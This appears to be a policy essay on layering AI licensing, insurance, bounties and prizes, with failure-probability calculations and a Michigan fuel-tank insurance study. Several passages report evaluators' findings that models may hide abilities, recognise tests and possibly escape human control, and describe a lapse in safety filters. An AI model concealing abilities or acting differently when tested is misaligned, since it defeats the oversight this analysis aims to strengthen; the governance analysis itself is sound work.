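Prizes can start immediately, since they don't depend on the other three instruments. Bounties need only a few enforceable rules. California already has some, but its fines are too small to fund a useful reward. If legislators offered rewards before writing clear rules and raising fines, they would mostly collect tips that no one could act on. They can protect whistleblowers from retaliation before doing either.

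Starting with compulsory insurance appeals to people who distrust government agencies, because insurers would write many of the detailed requirements. But if victims can't win in court, the policies will be cheap and change nothing. CSIS argues that better information would make insurers' other problems easier to solve. Trout argues that laws requiring companies to disclose breaches made it harder for them and their cyber insurers to hide bad news, so both worked more on preventing harm. This suggests requiring incident reports and outside verification first, then adding a modest insurance mandate and expanding it as insurers learn.

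A licence could come last, when good tests exist and the authority has staff who understand them. But that could take years, and dangerous models might arrive first. California's criteria for verifiers may not be ready until 2028, and Connecticut's evaluation of its pilot isn't due until January 2029.

A cruder licence could start sooner. The authority might at first require only a few things it can check without settled science, such as protection of the model's weights, a completed set of dangerous-capability tests and proof that an outside assessor has had access. It could refuse a licence if any of these was missing, and add harder conditions as verifiers and insurers supplied evidence. The authority would still make mistakes, and some would delay useful models, but most of these delays should be short because a developer can supply a missing document or finish a test in weeks.

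Any safe harbour should wait until verifiers have a record that courts and insurers can examine. Companies that had built their plans around reduced liability would fight hard to keep it, even if the certificates turned out to mean little. Connecticut's end date is a sensible precaution against this, because the benefit ends in 2030 unless legislators renew it.

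## Testing whether the combination is more robust

The combination is robust if it would still restrain dangerous projects when one of its instruments failed. An authority might license a model it has misjudged, an insurer might charge a reckless developer the standard premium, or an engineer who knows about a violation might keep quiet. If the combination is robust, someone else would usually stop the project anyway. Four instruments could easily do more good than one under ordinary conditions and still all fail at the same time.

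### Why economists combine rules and liability

*A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) gives the standard argument for combining liability with safety regulation. Regulators make mistakes because they don't know exactly how dangerous each company is. Liability gives companies too little reason to be careful, because victims may never sue and the company may be unable to pay. Neither is always better, and using both generally works better than using one.

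Suppose a regulator can't tell which of two developers is more dangerous. A basic safeguard costs $10 million a year and prevents $20 million of expected harm at either company. A stronger one costs $60 million and prevents another $100 million at the more dangerous developer, but only $10 million at the safer one. The more dangerous developer is rich, so its owners would bear three-quarters of the cost of an accident, while the safer developer's owners would bear an eighth.

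| Policy | Dangerous developer buys | Safer developer buys | Net benefit per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule requiring the basic safeguard | Basic | Basic | $20 million |
| Rule requiring both safeguards | Both | Both | $10 million |
| Liability alone | Both | Neither | $50 million |
| Liability plus the basic rule | Both | Basic | $60 million |

The basic rule makes the safer developer take precautions even though it has too little money for liability to deter it. Liability gives the dangerous developer a reason to do more, even though the regulator can't tell which developer is dangerous. But this works only if the dangerous developer knows it is dangerous and is rich enough to pay for an accident. If its owners would bear only half the cost of an accident, the stronger safeguard would save them $50 million, less than it costs, so they wouldn't buy it. The combination would then achieve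 no more than the basic rule alone.

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson gave a different argument in 1990, based on companies not knowing how much care a court will require. Suppose a developer can pay for the whole $200 billion accident, which has a 0.1% chance of happening each year. If a court would certainly find the developer careless for omitting the $60 million precaution, omitting it costs an average of $200 million a year. If the chance of that finding is only 25%, the average cost falls to $50 million and the developer omits the precaution. A rule requiring the precaution solves this, and it can be less strict than it would have to be without liability.

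Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found that this argument needs one more premise, which they consider mild. For AI, the important assumption is that the law uses negligence, because under strict liability the court's view of a precaution would not matter.

D'Antoni and Tabbach, in *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation*, also find that a combination may be best when compensation is only partial, as it is for death. Their analysis is about victims who can reduce their own exposure, so it fits a hospital deciding how far to rely on an AI model better than it fits a bystander in a pandemic.

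Some risks may need only one instrument. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, lists four factors that determine whether regulation or liability works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. If a catastrophe would bankrupt the developer and be hard to trace, that favours regulation. The developer's better knowledge of the risk favours liability, and cost usually does too, because courts act only after someone is harmed. Shavell concludes that liability suits ordinary accidents, but that serious hazards to health or the environment need direct rules.

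Another argument for several instruments is a rule associated with the economist Jan Tinbergen, under which a government with several separate targets generally needs at least as many separate instruments. Developers' four incentive problems therefore seem to justify four instruments. However, the rule assumes that the government knows what each instrument does, that no two have the same effect, and that all of them work. If each target has only one instrument and that instrument fails, nothing else addresses the target. Robustness therefore requires overlap between instruments, which looks wasteful under Tinbergen's rule.

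### Three checks and a shared fault

Suppose a hypothetical dangerous project has a 30% chance of getting past the licensing authority, a 50% chance of getting past the insurer and a 60% chance of going unreported despite the bounty. If these failures are independent, the project escapes all three checks 9% of the time, since 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.09. If there is also a 20% chance of a fault that disables all three at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure, the project escapes about 27% of the time, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.272.

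| Instruments in use | Escapes if failures are independent | Escapes with the shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 9% | 27% |
| Licence and insurance | 15% | 32% |
| Licence and bounty | 18% | 34% |
| Insurance and bounty | 30% | 44% |
| Licence alone | 30% | 44% |

With these figures, the regime still works fairly well if it loses only the bounty or only the insurance. Losing the licence is much worse, especially if a legislature repeals it. When officials merely misjudge an application, the licence conditions remain in force and employees can still report violations. After a repeal, there may be nothing unlawful to report. Insurance would then be the only check, and half of all dangerous projects would escape it even without the shared fault.

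The shared fault more than doubles the project's chance of escape even if it doesn't raise any instrument's overall failure rate. If those rates stay at 30%, 50% and 60%, and the fault accounts for 20 percentage points of each, the rates when the fault is absent are 12.5%, 37.5% and 50%. Overall, the project escapes about 22% of the time, compared with 9% if the instruments failed independently.

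A shared fault also changes where a government should spend its money. Halving the insurer's failure rate reduces escapes from 27% to 24%, while halving the chance of the shared fault reduces them to 18%. Adding a fourth check that misses half of dangerous projects, but is immune to the shared fault, would reduce them to 14%. A mediocre inspector who uses different evidence can therefore be more useful than an excellent one who relies on the same tests as everybody else.

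Prizes reduce the number of dangerous projects by making safety cheaper. They don't belong in this calculation because they don't catch anyone, but a published safety method keeps working even if every enforcement body fails. If ten dangerous projects start each year and 27% escape detection, an average of 2.7 escape. If a prize-winning method makes four of the ten safe, the average falls to 1.6. The actual improvement would probably be smaller, because the developers that ignore a cheap safety method may also be the best at avoiding inspectors.

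### When nobody can measure the danger

The most serious weakness these measures share is that nobody may know how dangerous a model is. Officials, insurers and employees would all look at much the same test results. If those results understate the danger, officials grant the licence, insurers charge a low premium and employees see nothing to report.

Anthropic's risk reports, which assess whether its models could cause a catastrophe, show how hard that risk is to measure. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August 2026 report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"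 and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

This was a fairly light review. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. The conclusion still poses a problem for insurers. If the risk is low because models can't yet do much harm, it will rise as they improve, but premiums won't rise with it if nobody can detect the change.

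METR has had similar trouble with other questions. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not use the results to establish an upper limit to the model's abilities. It judged from other evidence that the model was roughly on trend. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

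Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that its models may have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, and may recognise tests more often than it realises. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that developers' safety claims are too imprecise to verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. The field first needs more evidence, and as much of it as possible should be public.

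Publication would help with the shared fault because outside scientists could look for mistakes that everyone else had made. But developers have commercial reasons to refuse. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help other developers go faster. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's interpretation.

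Some failures are much simpler. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the gap in filtering lasted 11 months and led Anthropic to downgrade its own February assessment. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Finding it required no new science, since a filter is either on or off. An insurer's scan, an inspector's checklist or an engineer with a reason to look could each have found it. Extra layers are most likely to help with faults like this, so a new regime should probably begin by checking plain facts and treat its judgements about a model's hidden goals as much less reliable.

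### The same advisers, the same law

Even where good measurements exist, a few people may interpret them for everyone. For example, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. If METR also trained the licensing authority's inspectors and advised the insurance pool, one mistaken assumption could affect the whole regime.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. Some of METR's staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, as METR discloses, and METR works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those people. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR's published criticism shows that evaluators can disagree with a company despite friendly ties, but even honest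 people may overlook the same danger when they share an office and friends.

In its October announcement about METR, Anthropic also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. Adding evaluators reduces the problem only if they use different methods and can form their views before hearing the others'. An authority could ask two teams to assess the same model separately and pay a third to challenge their conclusions. This is expensive because few people have the skills, but it addresses the shared fault directly.

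Political capture could disable all the instruments at once, even if the experts are right. A single federal statute might set weak licence conditions, cap liability, and limit the fines that pay for bounties. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, discusses a leaked draft bill in which Anthropic reworked the FRONTIER Act, tightening some parts and loosening others. It would have overridden much state law. Nathan Calvin, a critic, thought it made it enormously hard for the executive branch to block a developer's models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better, and pointed out that it had argued for a stronger version of California's SB 53 than the one that passed.

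The episode shows that a regulated company can help write the law that creates its regulator, and that one law can affect several layers, though it doesn't show that Anthropic wanted weak rules in general. Leaving liability to state courts, licences to a federal agency and bounty awards to a separate office would make capture harder, but a president and Congress who agreed could still weaken all three.

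### Projects abroad and in secret

A developer in another country doesn't need the licence, and no domestic law makes it buy insurance. Its employees may be unable to report safely, and the government may never collect a fine it wins against the developer. If one in five dangerous projects is out of reach in this way, that alone produces the 20% shared fault.

Governments can partly address the risk from foreign developers by requiring them to accept the same conditions before selling to domestic customers. This works for companies that want to sell there, but not for military projects or models whose weights anyone can download. Controls on advanced chips may slow such projects, and bounties for informants abroad could make those controls more effective. But if several countries can build dangerous systems, the regime will eventually need agreements between them. Cotra likewise thinks shared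 standards for loss of control would have to apply internationally.

A secret domestic project is easier to find because it needs chips, electricity and skilled staff. A data-centre operator might notice a large unlicensed training run, and a bounty gives its employees a reason to report it. As training becomes cheaper, though, fewer people need to know about the project. Insurance is nearly useless here because nobody applies to insure a project they are hiding.

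Some accidents would also be too large to compensate. This weakens insurance and fines at once, because both are limited by what somebody can pay, but an authority could still refuse a licence. For the largest dangers, the regime therefore comes closer to relying on the licence alone.

### Leaking tanks in Michigan

The closest thing to an experiment on adding a second instrument comes from petrol stations. In 1988 the US government set technical standards for underground fuel tanks and required owners to show that they could pay for leaks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana each created a fund that met this requirement for the owners. Such funds typically charged about $100 per tank per year, regardless of the tank's condition, and got most of their money from a fuel tax.

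By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax, while Michigan closed its fund to new claims and made owners buy private insurance from July 1995. Private insurers charged by risk. One listed annual cover at $185 for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for an old single-walled one. The federal technical standards were the same in all three states, so the main difference was whether the price of insurance reflected the risk.

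Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared leaks before and after the change, using state records of about 236,000 tanks:

| State | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's did, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's starting rate. Yin and colleagues estimate that the switch prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs. Roughly half of the difference between the states came from sites that stayed open and leaked less. Most of the rest came from closures, because Michigan closed leakier sites than Illinois did, though not a larger share of its sites.

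The study also suggests that insurance can help when a rule is weak. Owners of old tanks had until the end of 1998 to meet the federal corrosion standard. Illinois lost many sites abruptly in 1999, but Michigan did not, apparently because owners there had already closed or upgraded their worst tanks. Insurance seems to have led owners to make some of the required changes before the rule took full effect. By contrast, officials who ran state funds were sometimes reluctant to withhold money from owners who had broken the technical standards, because that would have delayed the cleanup.

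In *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) explain that fines and safety mandates may not be enough for small tank owners, because some go bankrupt instead of paying the fine and some ignore the mandates. An insurer can charge owners a premium, or refuse them cover, before any leak occurs.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Michigan began with older tanks and more leaks, so its leak rate had more room to fall. If Michigan's rate without the reform had fallen by the same proportion as Illinois's, it would have reached about 3.5 leaks per 100 sites. By that comparison, private insurance prevented about 2,000 leaks. Owners might also have hidden more leaks once a claim raised their premiums, although the fine for hiding one was $11,000 a day and buyers usually test a site. The study compared only three states,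 so some other change in Michigan could explain part of the difference. Yin and colleagues wanted researchers to repeat the study in the nine states that later closed their own funds.

Before the reform, Michigan had more than 1,500 leaks a year that insurers could learn from, and a typical cleanup cost about $125,000. Insurers knew which tanks would probably leak because steel corrodes with age. Frontier AI has a handful of developers, no record of catastrophes and no equivalent of a tank's age. The study is good evidence that pricing risk can add to a technical rule when insurers can assess the risk. It supports insuring common AI accidents much more strongly than insuring against an unprecedented disaster.

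### The case for doing less

Liability alone needs no new agency, and a court can study an accident that has happened instead of predicting one. Under strict liability, a developer worth more than $120 billion would take the $60 million precaution even without a licence or an insurer, so the other instruments may add little when the company is that rich and the accident costs $200 billion. But liability is too weak an incentive for start-ups, or for accidents costing trillions, and it only works if there is still a court after the first disaster.

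Licensing alone puts one body in charge and doesn't require anyone to price the danger, so a government might reasonably spend its whole budget on making that body excellent. With the 20% shared fault, a licence alone would match the full combination if the authority missed 9% of dangerous projects in normal conditions, instead of 30%. The choice therefore depends partly on whether money can buy that improvement, and at present it probably can't, because there are too few people to hire. An insurer or informant can also bring evidence the authority doesn't have, and a minimum standard still gives developers no reason to exceed it.

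Supporters of a ban can reply that all these instruments require somebody to judge how much danger is acceptable, which nobody knows how to do. They can add that a ban needs only a line that developers may not cross. But that line can be hard to draw. Lorica asks whether a ban on self-improving AI would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. A ban on training above a compute threshold would be clearer, though it would stop harmless models and give up their benefits. Officials would still have to detect violations, so even a ban would need inspectors and probably bounties. A ban makes most sense for people who think the danger is close and can't be measured.

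The case for existing law is that governments should punish harmful conduct regardless of the tool used. In *Shaping the AI Revolution*, Mittelsteadt (2024) notes that fraud and murder have been crimes for centuries, while rules about a particular technology soon become outdated. The US Food and Drug Administration had approved more than 900 medical devices that use AI by late 2024 under its ordinary process. Mittelsteadt also argues that society discovers a technology's dangers by using it widely, and that no laboratory test can certify a model as free of risk.

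This is persuasive for chatbots, medical devices and most other applications. It is weaker for a model that escapes or is stolen, because the harm may begin before there is an application to regulate. Learning from use also works only if people survive the mistakes. A licence doesn't have to demand zero risk. Mittelsteadt wants more government expertise, better measurement and prizes for tools that trace harmful content to its source, so his approach could supply parts of the combination even if he rejected the licence.

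Extra layers also delay more safe projects. Suppose each of the three checks wrongly delays 5% of safe projects, so that together they delay about 14%. Out of 100 projects, ten of them dangerous, adding insurance and a bounty to a licence would delay about eight more safe projects and stop 1.7 more dangerous ones, if the shared fault is present a fifth of the time. If each wrongful delay costs $1 billion, the extra layers are worth having only if a dangerous project that gets past the checks does more than about $5 billion of expected harm. A 1% chance of a $1 trillion accident is $10 billion of expected harm, enough to justify them, but at a 0.1% chance the expected harm is only $1 billion. People who think catastrophes are very unlikely can therefore consistently prefer a simpler regime.

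Layers can also weaken each other. Mittelsteadt warns that overlapping and contradictory rules can keep officials and companies from responding when a threat appears. People may also be less careful because they expect somebody else to notice a problem. If the authority's failure rate rose to 50%, the insurer's to 75% and the informants' to 80%, all three would miss a dangerous project 30% of the time, even if their failures were independent. That is no better than an attentive licensing authority working alone.

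A regime can limit this by making one official responsible for the final decision to stop a project, and by penalising each body for what it misses regardless of what the others missed. It should also drop any layer that isn't contributing.

### Signs that a layer has failed

A few observations would justify repairing or removing an instrument:

| Instrument | Warning signs |
|---|---|
| Licence | The authority never refuses or delays an application; deadlines often pass without a proper review; users keep finding dangerous abilities that the application ruled out |
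| Insurance | Careful and careless developers pay the same premium; policies exclude the catastrophes they were meant to cover; no insurer has ever required a safeguard |
| Bounty | Journalists learn of violations before officials do; employees report but investigators don't reply; nearly all tips come from outsiders |
| Prize | No developer uses the winning method a year later; winners had finished the work before the contest began |

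Some of these signs are ambiguous. An authority may never refuse a licence because developers have learned what it requires, and whistleblowers may send no tips because there are no violations to report. A government therefore needs tests whose answers it already knows.

One test would be to plant 20 harmless faults, such as a disabled filter or a missing test record, with the developer's agreement, and see which of them the authority's inspectors and the insurer's engineers find. If the inspectors miss 30% of the faults, the engineers miss 50%, and their misses are independent, about three faults should escape both teams. The chance that seven or more would escape both is about 2%. A result that high would suggest that the teams use the same methods or are relying on each other. The test can't reveal a danger that nobody has imagined, because somebody has to think of a fault before planting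 it.
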